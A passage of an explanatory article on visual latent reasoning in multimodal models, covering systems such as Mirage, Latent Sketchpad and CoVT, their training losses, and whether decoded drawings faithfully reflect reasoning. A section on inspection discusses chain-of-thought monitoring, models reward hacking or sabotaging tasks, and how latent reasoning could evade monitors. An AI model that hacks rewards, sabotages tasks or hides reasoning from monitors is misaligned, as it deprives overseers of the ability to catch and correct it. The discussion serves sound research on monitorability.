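# Decodable visual latents as a way to inspect multimodal reasoning, and their limits

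## What is visual latent reasoning, and why decode it?

In visual latent reasoning, an AI model that works with both pictures and text does part of its reasoning in continuous vectors, which are long lists of numbers, instead of words. A visual latent is one of these vectors, or a block of them, generated between the question and the answer. Designers intend it to carry visual content, such as the look of a small region of a photograph or a route across a map. The first systems of this kind appeared in 2025. Because people can't read the vectors directly, some research groups add a decoder, a separate network that turns the latents into a sketch, a mask, a depth map or a sentence. Others don't decode the latents and judge them only by whether the answers improve.

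### How a multimodal model gets from a picture to an answer

For example, a model might be given a picture of a three-by-three maze and asked for the moves from start to goal. The start is at the top left, the goal is at the bottom right, and there are holes in the centre and bottom left squares. Going down first leads to a dead end, so the only safe route is right, right, down, down.

Most models in this field share a three-part design, which Li, Sun and colleagues describe in *Latent Visual Reasoning* (2025). A vision encoder divides the picture into small patches and computes vectors for them, called visual tokens. A connector, or projector, converts these into the format that the language model uses for words. In the notation of *Latent Sketchpad* (2025), a system with a decoder that can draw its latents, the encoder outputs $n_v$ vectors of length $d_v$, and the connector changes their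 length to $d_h$, the length of the language model's word vectors. The language model then receives a single sequence containing vectors for both the patches of the maze and the words of the question.

This sequence passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector, called the hidden state, for every position. An output layer uses the final hidden state at the last position to assign a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) in a fixed vocabulary. The program picks a token, looks up its vector, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again to get the next token.

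One such run, or forward pass, can do only a limited amount of calculation. Models usually get around this with chain-of-thought, in which they write out intermediate steps and take them back in as input. Linch (2026), in *What is neuralese and why is it bad?*, compares this loop to keeping a journal. For the maze, the steps might read: down leads to a dead end, so go right; the centre is a hole, so go right again; then down twice. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that in a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, information can travel from later layers back to earlier ones only through tokens already written. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to go through the text.

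But when a model outputs a text token, it discards nearly all the information in its hidden state. The hidden state holds thousands of numbers, whereas a choice among 150,000 tokens carries about 17 bits. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) lists this loss among the incentives for moving reasoning into continuous vectors. The problem is easy to see with images. *Machine Mental Imagery* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a jigsaw puzzle, where people picture how two pieces might fit without first describing every contour in words.

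### Latent mode

Yang and colleagues built a system named Mirage, and most later designs follow its basic mechanism. The model has two modes. In text mode it works as above. When it generates a special token that opens a latent block, it switches to latent mode: the program skips the output layer and feeds the final hidden state straight back in as the next input. After a set number of steps, $K$, a second special token closes the block and text resumes. These two tokens are the boundary markers. If $h_t$ is the final hidden state at position $t$, $e_{t+1}$ the next input vector and $E$ the table of word vectors, then

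$$e_{t+1} = \begin{cases} E(\text{token chosen from } h_t) & \text{in text mode} \\ h_t & \text{in latent mode.} \end{cases}$$

Some systems also pass $h_t$ through a small projection layer first. On the maze, a model might start by writing that it needs to trace the route. It would then open a block, generate eight vectors, close the block and write "right, right, down, down". Mirage produces one block per problem. ILVR, the system in *Interleaved Latent Visual Reasoning with Selective Perceptual Modeling* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), opens a new block at each stage of the reasoning, so one block could stand for the maze after the first two moves and another for the maze at the end.

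The blocks are short, usually between four and sixteen vectors, and engineers normally fix the length in advance. Li and colleagues tried letting their system, LVR, stop when its hidden state came close to a learned "end" vector. Accuracy on V*, a test of finding small details in images, fell from 81.7% to 39.8% because the model often failed to stop, so they kept the fixed length. Since the length is normally fixed, an inspector cannot treat a long block as a sign of a hard problem, as one might with a long written argument.

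*Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) gives the sequence as input, opening marker, latents $z_1, \dots, z_K$, closing marker, answer. Each latent can depend on the image, the question and earlier latents, but not on the answer. The latents come before the answer, so they can influence it. But the maze and the question are still in the input when the model writes its answer, so it can work out the route directly from them. In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) write the intended process as a chain, $X \to Z \to Y$, from input through latents to answer. They found that altering $Z$ barely changed the answer in the systems they tested.

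### How training gives latents their visual content

Ordinary training data contains pictures, questions and answers, but no record of what a solver might have pictured along the way. Designers fill this gap with helper images. For maze problems, Yang and colleagues drew the correct moves on the map in red arrows. They then gave a large vision-language model the maze, the answer and this helper image, and had it write reasoning that used the image. The resulting training example consists of some text, the helper image, more text and the answer, in that order. *Multimodal Latent Reasoning via Predictive Embeddings* (2026) describes a common variant in which an external vision tool produces the helper image, as a depth map or a segmentation mask.

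In training, a latent block takes the place of the helper image. A vision encoder (or, in some systems, the model itself) turns the helper image into $K$ target vectors, called oracle latents, and the model learns to generate vectors close to them. The model needs to generate its own latents because the helper image, such as a solved maze, won't be available when the model is in use.

Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, express the first stage of training for four of these systems in one formula. Training adjusts the model to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

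$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \gamma\, L_{\text{align}}$$

Its two parts, the text loss and the alignment loss, are averages over the $T$ text tokens and the $K$ latents:

$$L_{\text{text}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{-\log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, z, y_{<t})}{T}, \qquad L_{\text{align}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\ell(\hat z_k, z_k^{*})}{K}$$

The text loss is the standard one for language models. It is small when the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns high probability to each correct token $y_t$, given the earlier tokens, the latents $z$ and the input $x$. The alignment loss measures how far each generated latent $\hat z_k$ is from its oracle latent $z_k^{*}$. The distance $\ell$ is either the squared distance between the two vectors or the cosine distance, which compares only their directions. The weight $\gamma$ scales the alignment loss.

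The $z$ in the first term can be either the oracle latents or the model's own. Mirage, LVR and ILVR all begin with teacher forcing, where the model receives the oracle latents as context while it learns to predict the text after them. At inference, the model must continue from its own latents, which may be much worse. Training can instead feed the model its own latents from the start, as Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) do in *Monet*.

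The weight on the latent term is 0.1 in *LanteRn* (2026), by Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues, 1 in ILVR, and 2 in the last supervised stage of Monet. Yang and colleagues put the weight on the text term instead. These numbers are not comparable, because LanteRn uses squared distance and the others use cosine distance. The methods also differ in where the oracle latents come from, which matters more.

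| Model | Source | Picture behind the target | How the oracle latents arise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirage | Yang and colleagues | A drawing made for the task, such as the maze with its route in red | Average pooling of the picture's patch vectors into $K$ vectors |
| LVR | Li and colleagues | A boxed region of the input image | The encoder's vectors for the patches in the box, one target each |
| LanteRn | Viveiros and colleagues | A boxed region of the input image | Encoder features of the region, averaged into $K$ vectors |
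| ILVR | Dong and colleagues | A helper image for each reasoning step | The $K$ features most similar to a query that a slowly updated copy of the model computes from the reasoning so far |
| Monet | Wang and colleagues | Mostly crops and highlighted regions, some new drawings | Latents from an earlier training stage, in which the latents could draw on the helper image |

(In their comparison of the systems, Viveiros and colleagues describe LVR as averaging its vectors too; the original paper mentions no such step.)

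The choice of target limits what a decoder can recover. In LVR and LanteRn, the target is a piece of the input image. For the maze, such a target could represent the top right corner but not the route, because the input doesn't show the route. Mirage's target includes the route, but averaging blends patches together, and Dong and colleagues argue that this kind of compression loses the detail needed for tasks like counting. ILVR therefore selects a few features and discards the rest.

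Monet's targets are further removed from pixels. Wang and colleagues first train a model on reasoning that contains real helper images. A frozen copy of it, the teacher, then processes those images, while a student copy generates latents at the same points. Only the latents, not the text after them, may draw on the helper image. Training pushes the student's internal representations of key words describing what the helper image shows towards the teacher's. The researchers let this training signal change the model only through the latents. Without that restriction, accuracy on V* fell from 82.2% to 46.1%. The resulting latents become the oracle latents for the next stage, which has no helper images. A Monet latent is therefore a good target mainly because it prepares the model for the right words, and training doesn't require it to resemble an image.

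### Visual supervision that does not last

All five recipes have a later stage without the alignment loss. In Mirage and ILVR, this is a second round of supervised training with the text loss alone. The model continues from its own latents, and because these are continuous, the training signal from later words flows back through them and changes them. Yang and colleagues argue that forcing the latents to match a picture uses up capacity the model needs for answering. Test results from Dong and colleagues partly support this. On a maze-planning benchmark, Mirage's score rose from 65.8% to 76.0% between the first and second stages, and ILVR's rose from 77.3% to 81.5%, though some of the improvement may come from the additional training.

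LVR, LanteRn and Monet drop the alignment loss when they move to reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model produces several responses to each question, and training makes the responses with higher rewards more likely. The standard algorithm needs a probability for every step, but a latent has none. Li and colleagues therefore record the latents of each response, replay them unchanged and compute the update from the text alone. Wang and colleagues instead give each latent an approximate probability, as if it were drawn at random from a bell curve centred on the vector that the current model would produce. Training then moves the model's latents towards those that preceded correct answers.

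Neither method rewards a latent for resembling a picture. Li and colleagues do reward the model for including the boundary markers, and when they removed that reward, the model drifted back to plain text. But the model can earn the reward whatever vectors it puts between the markers.

The designs range from explicit images to unconstrained latents, with decodable latents in between. With explicit images, the model, or a tool it calls, produces an actual picture of the maze with arrows on it. This takes considerable computing time; Dong and colleagues report that ILVR runs up to 18 times faster than methods that generate images. Decodable latents, such as those in Latent Sketchpad, are trained or built so that a separate decoder can turn them into an image, a map or text. Unconstrained latents do not have to be readable by the end of training, and those in *Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning*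 (2025) never have to be at any stage. Its training temporarily cuts the answer off from the image, so that visual information has to pass through the latents, in whatever form proves useful.

Mirage, LVR, LanteRn, ILVR and Monet are harder to place on the scale because their training starts with targets that come from pictures and ends with the latents unconstrained. The latents may keep some visual structure from the first stage, but this needs to be tested, even if a paper's abstract says "trained with visual supervision".

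### What an inspector loses

Suppose the model sends a robot into a hole. If its chain-of-thought is written out, an engineer can look for the sentence where it went wrong, such as one that wrongly describes the centre square as safe. The engineer can't do this when the reasoning consists of eight unconstrained vectors, because they contain no sentences to read.

The same loss worries people who monitor AI systems for misconduct. Korbak and colleagues note that the written reasoning of models that exploit flaws in their training or sabotage a task often reveals this, in phrases as plain as "Let's hack", and that an automated monitor can catch it. They warn that models which reason in latent space might not need to put any of this into words. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) says that the company has so far relied on written reasoning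 as one of its means of monitoring, and that its researchers expect this to get harder as models become more intelligent. The issue reached a wider public in September 2026. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, relayed a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had built its Astra model on an architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that this, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". That dispute concerns general reasoning, mostly about text, but visual latents are hard to check for the same reason.

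Some evidence suggests that the loss is only partial. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) gave small language models questions with and without a hint at the correct answer, and counted a model as relying on the hint when its answer changed to match. They then compared ways of detecting this from the hinted run alone. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, worked most consistently, whether the model reasoned in words or in latents. A monitor trained on text decoded from the latents did about as well as the probe on maths problems, but not on everyday question answering. Overall, detection depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on the form of the reasoning. The study covered only one-billion-parameter models and a single, rather simple behaviour, so the result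 may not carry over to larger systems. A probe also detects only what it was trained to detect, so this one would flag that the model relied on a hint without showing which square of the maze the model took to be safe.

A decoder could recover that kind of detail, but it could also mislead. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) warns that, for latent reasoning in general, an unreliable reading tool can lead people to watch the wrong features and miss the computation that causes harm. For example, an engineer who knows she can't read eight latent vectors may still trust a neat drawing of a route decoded from them, even if the drawing is wrong.

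### Faithful inspection

Inspecting a latent through a decoder is faithful when the decoded output shows what the latent contains and the model's answer depends on that content.

Suppose the decoder draws the maze with a red line along the top row and down the right-hand side. The first condition can fail because of the decoder. If it also receives features of the original picture, it can copy the squares and holes from them, and if it was trained on thousands of solved mazes, it might fill in a plausible route by itself. One check is to give it a latent from a different maze, keep everything else the same and see whether the line moves. The second condition concerns the model. It can be checked by keeping the picture and question fixed, replacing the latent block with one that encodes a different route, such as down, down, right, right, and seeing whether the answer changes to match. If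 the model still answers "right, right, down, down", the drawing may accurately show what the latent encodes without showing how the model found its answer.

*CALR* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between "latent reliance" and "reasoning capability", and shows that a system can have one without the other. It examines two earlier systems that compress written derivations, rendered as images, into latents. In the first, which uses discrete codes, a decoder could recover intermediate reasoning from the latents, yet deleting them lowered accuracy only from 0.53 to 0.51. In the second, which uses continuous latents, deleting them lowered accuracy from 0.43 to 0.01, but replacing them with latents from a different problem left it at 0.42. The second system therefore needed something in those positions, but the specific content made little difference to accuracy. Decoding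 its latents also recovered no chain of reasoning.

The continuous system meets the reliance condition as *CALR* defines it, since disabling its latents changes the answer. This test is too weak for an inspector, who needs to know whether the answer depends on the content the decoder displays. Disabling the latents cannot show that, because the model may fail just because its input has an unfamiliar shape. Testing it in the maze requires swapping one route for another in the latents.

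## How does Latent Sketchpad turn hidden states into drawings?

Latent Sketchpad lets a multimodal model draw rough pictures while it works on a problem. Huanyu Zhang, Wenshan Wu and colleagues at Microsoft Research and several universities described it in *Latent Sketchpad*, released in October 2025. They added two networks to an existing model. The Vision Head turns the model's hidden states into visual latents, which go back into the model as input for the text that follows. The Sketch Decoder turns the same latents into a picture for people to look at.

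The Sketch Decoder is outside the reasoning loop. The model takes the latents as input, not the decoded picture, so switching the decoder off wouldn't change any answer. Any benefit from drawing must come from the latents, and a clear picture doesn't show that they help.

### The maze task

Zhang and colleagues trained and tested the system on MazePlanning, a dataset they built. Each maze is a small grid with black walls, a green arrow at the start, a red circle at the goal, and only one route between them. The training set has 47,800 mazes in five sizes, from 3×4 squares to 5×5. The main test set has 100 new mazes of each size, 500 in all. A second test set has 200 mazes of 6×6 squares, a size not used in training. Solutions to the 6×6 mazes average about 23 moves, compared with 11 for the 5×5 mazes, so they are harder than one extra row and column would suggest.

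The possible moves are "turn left", "turn right" and "go forward", which continues to the next turn or junction. The model solves a maze in stages, and at each stage it describes the next stretch of corridor, lists a few moves between a pair of tags, and then draws the maze with the path so far. In one training example, the first stage leads round four corners, the second leads round two more, and the third turns left at a junction and reaches the exit. To make such examples, the researchers worked out the correct moves for every maze and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write matching descriptions.

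At test time, a program inserts the start-of-image marker after each closing tag, so the model doesn't choose when to draw. Each drawing comes after the moves it should show, so it can influence only the moves in later stages. The last drawing, which should show the complete route, therefore can't influence the answer. Solutions average 1.9 stages in the smallest mazes and 3.1 in the 5×5 mazes, which leaves only one or two drawings per maze that could help the model.

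### Generating the latents

Most of the systems described so far generate between four and sixteen latents per block. Latent Sketchpad generates as many as the vision encoder would compute for a real picture. When Dong and colleagues re-ran the system on Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, it generated 256 latents for a picture of 448 by 448 pixels. The latents also have the same format as the encoder's output before the connector converts it for the language model. A decoder that works on the encoder's features should therefore also work on the generated latents.

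Suppose the model has just listed its first few moves in the input maze, $X_0$, and is starting its first drawing, $X_1$. For each vector of the drawing, the backbone (the original multimodal model) runs a forward pass and produces a hidden state. The Vision Head gathers this hidden state and two sets of earlier ones. Those at the positions of all earlier images form what Zhang and colleagues call the global context, and those at the positions already filled in the current drawing form the local context. A projection converts all these hidden states to the length of the vision encoder's vectors.

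The Vision Head then applies attention, an operation that updates a vector by mixing in information from other vectors, giving more weight to the more relevant ones. Two cross-attention layers add information from the earlier images to the vectors of the current drawing. When the Vision Head gets to the top right corner, for example, it can retrieve the position of the walls in the same corner of $X_0$. Eight self-attention layers pass information between the vectors of the current drawing, so that a line can continue from one patch into the next. Both kinds of attention are causal, meaning that each vector can receive information only from what came before it.

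The output is one finished latent. Another projection, $P$, converts it to the language model's format, and it becomes the next input. For the latent at position $t$ of drawing $k$, the two steps are

$$l^{*}_{k,t} = \text{VisionHead}\big(\underbrace{h_{0}, \dots, h_{k-1}}_{\text{earlier images}};\ \underbrace{h_{k,1}, \dots, h_{k,t}}_{\text{current drawing}}\big), \qquad e_{t+1} = P(l^{*}_{k,t}).$$

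Here each $h_j$ stands for all the hidden states of image $j$. After a fixed number of these rounds, the end-of-image marker closes the block and text resumes. Zhang and colleagues added the Vision Head, which Mirage lacks, because fine visual detail tends to fade from the hidden states during long reasoning. The Vision Head also makes the maze walls easy to reproduce, since the system can copy them from the input.

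### Training the backbone, then the Vision Head

The researchers used two backbones, Google's Gemma3 with 12 billion parameters and Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion. They first fine-tuned each backbone on MazePlanning for two epochs, or passes through the data. During this stage they randomly hid the drawings, with a probability of 0.5, and left only the input maze always visible. One model could then work either with text alone or with text and drawings. This probably also taught the backbone to manage without the drawings. (Another appendix describes the fine-tuning of Gemma3 as text-only, in which case that backbone had no practice with intermediate drawings at all.)

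Next they froze the backbone and trained the Vision Head from scratch for five epochs, using a single loss:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = D\big(l^{*}_{X_k},\, l_{X_k}\big)$$

The alignment loss uses a distance $D$ to compare the oracle latent $l_{X_k}$, which consists of the vision encoder's features for the true drawing, with $l^{*}_{X_k}$, the Vision Head's prediction of it. In the main version, $D$ is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between their corresponding numbers.

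Latent Sketchpad keeps its alignment loss until training ends, whereas Mirage, LVR and the other systems in the previous section eventually drop theirs. The loss keeps the latents in a format the decoder can handle, but it is also the only thing that shapes them. The Vision Head gets no signal from the text or the answer, so training rewards it for latents that match the right picture, whether or not they help the backbone choose its next moves.

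The Sketch Decoder's one role in training is to vary the input drawings. Before adding a drawing to a training example as input, the researchers pass it through the vision encoder and the decoder up to three times. Each pass keeps the layout but slightly changes the appearance, which should push the model to attend to the structure of the maze. This variation may also prepare the backbone for the imperfect drawings it will get from the Vision Head.

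### From latents to a picture

The Sketch Decoder uses the decoder half of a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks in which one compresses an image into a compact code and the other expands the code back into pixels. Zhang and colleagues took this decoder from the image generator SDXL and left it unchanged. The vision encoder's features have a different format from the VAE's codes, so a transformer called AlignerNet, with 12 encoder and 12 decoder layers, converts the features into codes. For each number in the code, AlignerNet predicts a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$. The program samples a code $\hat z$ from these bell curves, and the VAE decoder turns it into a picture $\hat x$.

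To train AlignerNet, the researchers start from a real sketch $x$. The vision encoder computes its features, which AlignerNet receives, and the VAE's encoder computes the code $z$ that AlignerNet should predict. The loss has three parts with equal weight:

$$L = L_{\text{rec}} + L_{\text{latent}} + L_{\text{emb}}$$

- $L_{\text{rec}}$ compares the pixels of $\hat x$ with those of $x$ and puts extra weight on the foreground, which a mask marks out. Most of a sketch is blank, so without this weighting a decoder could score well by drawing almost nothing.
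- $L_{\text{latent}}$ is the negative log-likelihood of the true code under AlignerNet's prediction. For a single number it equals $\log \sigma + (z-\mu)^2 / 2\sigma^2$ plus a constant, so an error costs more when the predicted spread is small.
- $L_{\text{emb}}$ is the mean squared distance between predicted and target embeddings of the image patches.

The decoder was trained on pictures from *Quick, Draw!*, a Google collection of 50 million doodles in 345 categories. It could also reconstruct real pictures from the MazePlanning test set, using features that three different vision encoders extracted from them. These reconstructions scored well on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity between images (its limits are discussed later). When the decoder works from generated latents instead, the walls and paths are usually clear but arrows and digits look rough.

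This design avoids both decoder problems described earlier, because the Sketch Decoder receives no side information and learned to draw from doodles rather than solved mazes. Any route in the picture therefore very probably comes from the latents. It is less certain how much the route reveals about the model's reasoning, because the Vision Head trained on thousands of solved mazes and has access to the original maze.

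### The effect on accuracy

Zhang and colleagues measured the success rate, the share of mazes where the model lists a complete, correct sequence of moves. Using text alone, Gemma3 solved 5.8% of the 500 test mazes before fine-tuning and 70.0% afterwards. Adding drawings raised the fine-tuned model's rate to 72.2%. For the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, drawings raised the rate from 52.6% to 53.0%. The progress rate, which measures how much of the route a model completes before its first mistake, rose by about half a percentage point or less for both models.

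The size of the effect depends on how long the researchers trained the connector during fine-tuning. The main results use two epochs for Gemma3 but only one for Qwen2.5-VL. An appendix gives the other combinations:

| Backbone | Connector training | Text only | With drawings | Difference, out of 500 mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3 | 1 epoch | 26.8% | 26.6% | −1 |
| Gemma3 | 2 epochs | 70.0% | 72.2% | +11 |
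| Qwen2.5-VL | 1 epoch | 52.6% | 53.0% | +2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 2 epochs | 82.4% | 82.0% | −2 |

Drawings made a visible difference in one of the four cases, where 6 of the 11 extra mazes solved were 4×4. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Gemma3 was too weak to benefit after one epoch, and that Qwen2.5-VL had little room to improve after two. Both explanations are possible, but Qwen2.5-VL still had 88 mazes unsolved after two epochs.

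Even the gain of 11 mazes out of 500 may be partly luck, since a success rate near 70% on that many mazes has a standard error of about two percentage points. Both modes were tested on the same mazes, so a paired comparison could be more precise, but it would require knowing how many mazes changed from wrong to right and how many changed from right to wrong. The researchers list only one random seed. Their more cautious claim, that the Vision Head adds drawings without noticeably harming accuracy, has better support.

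On the 6×6 mazes, Gemma3 solved 16 of 200 (8.0%) with text alone and 20 (10.0%) with drawings. Its sketches deteriorated as the solution went on, until it lost track of its position. Qwen2.5-VL solved 5.5% with text alone and did not clearly benefit from drawing, partly because its sketches failed to preserve the layout. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its larger visual vectors, which each join four encoder features and would need more training data.

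They also tested the system with parts removed or changed. With the connector frozen during fine-tuning, Gemma3 solved only 9.4% of the standard mazes and often confused left and right. Replacing the L1 distance with cosine similarity in the Vision Head's loss lowered performance by less than one percentage point. Leaving out the repeated reconstruction of training drawings lowered success with drawings from 72.2% to 54.2%, well below the 70.0% that the full version of Gemma3 achieved without drawings.

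That last result could mean that bad latents harm the answer, which would be evidence that the model uses them. But the reconstruction step may also have made the backbone itself better at mazes. A text-only score for the version without that step would help separate these explanations, but Zhang and colleagues don't report one.

A stronger sign that pictures can help with these mazes comes from Liquid, a different kind of model that generates images as sequences of discrete tokens, just as it generates text. A version fine-tuned to answer in text alone solved 38.2% of the mazes, and one that also generated pictures solved 63.8%. But its pictures were less stable and sometimes changed the walls. The two versions were also trained differently, so some of the gain may come from learning to draw the mazes rather than from having the drawings at test time.

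### When the drawing and the answer disagree

Zhang and colleagues scored the drawings separately from the moves. The layout consistency rate, the share of drawings that keep the start, goal and walls in place, was 99.3% for Gemma3 and 98.8% for Qwen2.5-VL. This mostly shows that the Vision Head can reproduce the input maze. The visual success rate also requires a valid path from start to goal, and it was 75.6% for Gemma3 and 66.6% for Qwen2.5-VL.

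Both models therefore drew a valid route more often than they listed the correct moves. If both rates cover the same mazes, the gap shows how often the drawing and the answer must have disagreed. Zhang and colleagues don't say how many mazes the visual success rates cover, but the figures are consistent with the 500 test mazes. The visual success rates correspond to exactly 378 and 333 of them, and the layout rates for the first and last drawings also correspond to whole numbers of mazes.

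Let $V$ be the set of mazes with a valid drawing and $A$ the set with a correct answer. The number with a valid drawing but a wrong answer is

$$|V| - |V \cap A| \;\geq\; |V| - |A|,$$

because the overlap can't be larger than $A$ itself. For Qwen2.5-VL this gives at least $333 - 265 = 68$ mazes, or 13.6% of the test set. For Gemma3 it gives at least $378 - 361 = 17$ mazes, or 3.4%.

These figures are minimums, and they would be 47.0% and 27.8% if every wrong answer came with a valid drawing. The calculation also leaves out mazes where the moves are right and the drawing is wrong. At least a fifth of Qwen2.5-VL's valid drawings accompanied a wrong answer. With two epochs of connector training, its visual success rate was 82.6% and its success rate was 82.0%, so the minimum falls to three mazes.

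Some of this disagreement may come from the scoring, since a single missing or extra turn makes a list of moves wrong, while the drawing only has to show a valid path. The training data may be another cause. In MazePlanning, the moves before a drawing are always correct, so a Vision Head that draws the moves in the text would produce the same drawings in training as one that ignores them and works out the route from the maze. The two would differ only after a wrong move, which never occurs in the training data. When Qwen2.5-VL lists a wrong turn, the Vision Head may therefore draw the right one.

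Zhang and colleagues take Gemma3's higher visual success rate (75.6%, against 70.0% for text only) as a sign that drawing supports the reasoning. A high visual success rate is weak evidence for this, because a complete route should appear only in the last drawing, after the model has finished its answer. Earlier drawings could still have helped with later moves.

If the listed moves lead into a dead end while the sketch shows the correct route to the exit, an inspector who looked only at the sketch would miss the mistake.

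### GPT-4o and other proprietary models

The researchers also connected the system to GPT-4o, and here the decoded pictures do enter the reasoning loop. They trained a Vision Head on a frozen Qwen2.5-VL backbone. GPT-4o pauses after each list of moves, the sketchpad draws the maze with the path so far, and GPT-4o receives the drawing as an ordinary image before continuing. Its success rate rose from 8.6% to 12.4%, and its progress rate from 30.7% to 39.8%.

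However, the sketchpad draws a picture only when all of GPT-4o's moves so far are correct, which requires a checker with access to the solution. No such checker would exist in normal use. GPT-4o never sees a picture of a wrong path, so receiving any picture signals that its moves so far are correct. A fairer comparison would confirm the correct moves in words at the same points. GPT-4o's starting score is also uncertain, because an appendix gives it as 4.6%, and the two baselines differ by more than the drawings raised the score. Whatever caused the improvement, the experiment tests pictures as input, not latents.

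In the same tests, OpenAI's o1 solved 15.2% of the mazes, o3-pro with tools 18.4%, and o4-mini 19.6%. Zhang and colleagues observed that such models often made the first moves correctly and then lost track of their position. These versions date from December 2024 to June 2025, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. *SketchVLM* (2026) uses a different task, judging whether a proposed path through a maze is valid. Google's Nano Banana Pro was right 93.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Researchers have also moved on to larger mazes, such as the 20×20 grids in *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), with shortest routes of up to 42 moves.

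### Later tests and successors

Dong and colleagues independently re-ran Latent Sketchpad on other problems. They fine-tuned it on 10,000 examples of science, logic and 3D reasoning and tested it on three benchmarks of visual and scientific reasoning. It scored 33.0% overall, compared with 32.8% for the same backbone without fine-tuning, 33.6% with text-only reasoning and 37.5% for their own system, ILVR. On each benchmark separately, it scored slightly below the backbone without fine-tuning.

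Dong and colleagues call the result tentative because they had to repair the official code to make it run. They also describe Latent Sketchpad as drawing once and then reasoning only in text. But on MazePlanning it draws after every stage, so their re-run may not have used it fully. Still, the re-run gives no reason to think that drawing helps much outside the mazes.

Other groups have since built on similar ideas. The system in *Sketch-in-Latents* (2025) also alternates between written thoughts and latent sketches. *LatentUM* (2026) describes maze data in which a new picture follows every action, which gives the pictures more chances to affect later moves. The *Xiaomi-Lens-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose latents decode into masks over regions of the original image.

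Another successor, *Scaffolding Minds* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on the value of copying a standard vision encoder, which is what makes Latent Sketchpad's latents decodable. It trained a new encoder solely to help a frozen model answer correctly, then used that encoder's output as the target for the latents. On mazes with holes, from 8×8 to 32×32 squares, this method averaged 72.0%, while five earlier latent methods that took their targets from standard visual features averaged between 55.5% and 65.5%. Latent Sketchpad wasn't among the five, and the new method's training doesn't require its latents to be readable.

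Zhang and colleagues do not report, in the main text or the appendices, replacing the latents to see whether the answer changes. Luo, Dugad and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Imagery That Matters*, and Viveiros and colleagues ran such tests on a combined seven systems other than Latent Sketchpad and mostly found small effects. The effects might be larger on mazes. In *Sketch, Don't Paint* (2026), which examines generated pictures rather than latents, removing or corrupting the pictures lowered accuracy on a maze-planning benchmark by 45 to 52 percentage points, but removing them made almost no difference on three other benchmarks.

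Latent Sketchpad would be unusually easy to test for reliance on its drawings, because its latents have the same format as the encoder's features of a real picture. After the first stage, a researcher could draw the same maze with a different path, encode it, and replace the model's own latents with the result. The text would still list the original moves. If the next moves continued from the end of the new path, the model would be relying on the drawing. If they continued from the end of the original path, it would be relying on the text.

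## How are latents decoded into masks, depth maps and edges?

The decoder in Latent Sketchpad receives only the latents, so whatever it draws must come from them. Decoders for masks, depth maps and edges often receive features of the original photograph as well. These extra features make their output sharper but harder to interpret. *Chain-of-Visual-Thought* (Qin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, CoVT, built mainly on Qwen2.5-VL. It generates up to 20 visual latents before it answers, and separate decoders can turn most of them into pictures.

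Qin and colleagues published a sample output in which the model is asked whether some books or a chair are closer to the camera. The model writes "The depth map of the image is", generates its depth latents, does the same for an edge map, and then answers that the books are closer. It doesn't compare the two objects in words first, so a person checking the answer has only the decoded maps to examine.

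### Four kinds of latent

Each kind of latent corresponds to an existing vision model, which Qin and colleagues call an expert. SAM outlines objects, DepthAnything v2 estimates which parts of a photo are near or far, PIDINet finds edges, and DINOv2 computes general-purpose features for each image patch.

| Latents | Expert | Role of the latent | Image features the decoder receives | Readable output |
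|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 segmentation | SAM | Each one prompts a mask | SAM's | 8 masks |
| 4 depth | DepthAnything v2 | Weights for the features at every position | DepthAnything's, from four layers | A depth map |
| 4 edge | PIDINet | Weights for the features at every position | PIDINet's, from four layers | An edge map |
| 4 DINO | DINOv2 | A prediction of DINOv2's features | None | None |

The version behind the main results has no edge latents, which leaves 16.

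The experts also provide the training targets, which they compute from the photo alone, without the question. For segmentation, SAM outlines everything it can find, and the researchers keep eight masks that pass a filter for area and stability. A photo of books and a chair would have the same eight target masks whether the question was about the chair or the carpet. A decoded map therefore shows how the model perceives the scene, and training does little to make it vary with the question. Like the crops in LVR, it can't show anything absent from the photo.

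### Masks

People normally use SAM by clicking on an object. SAM converts the click into a prompt vector, combines this with its features of the image, and outlines the object. CoVT uses a latent instead of a click. A projection layer converts each segmentation latent into a prompt $u_i$ in SAM's format, and SAM's decoder $g$ computes the mask:

$$\hat M_i = g(u_i, f)$$

Here $f$ is SAM's features of the photo, and the mask gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1. A click on a dog provides only two coordinates, but SAM returns a detailed outline of the dog because the detail comes from $f$. A latent holds more than two numbers, but it could work similarly, by indicating an object whose outline SAM then finds.

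The eight masks have no natural order, so the training program first pairs predicted masks with target masks, using the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the lowest total loss. One part of the loss, the Dice loss, measures overlap:

$$L_{\text{dice}} = 1 - \frac{2\sum_x a_x b_x}{\sum_x (a_x + b_x)}$$

Here $a_x$ and $b_x$ are the values of the predicted and target masks at pixel $x$. If both masks cover 100 pixels and share 80 of them, the loss is $1 - 160/200 = 0.2$. The other part, the focal loss, puts extra weight on pixels the prediction gets badly wrong.

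### A worked depth map

For depth, the decoder is little more than a multiplication. DepthAnything's encoder provides features from four of its layers, $F_0$ to $F_3$, and each depth latent $T_i$ works with one of them:

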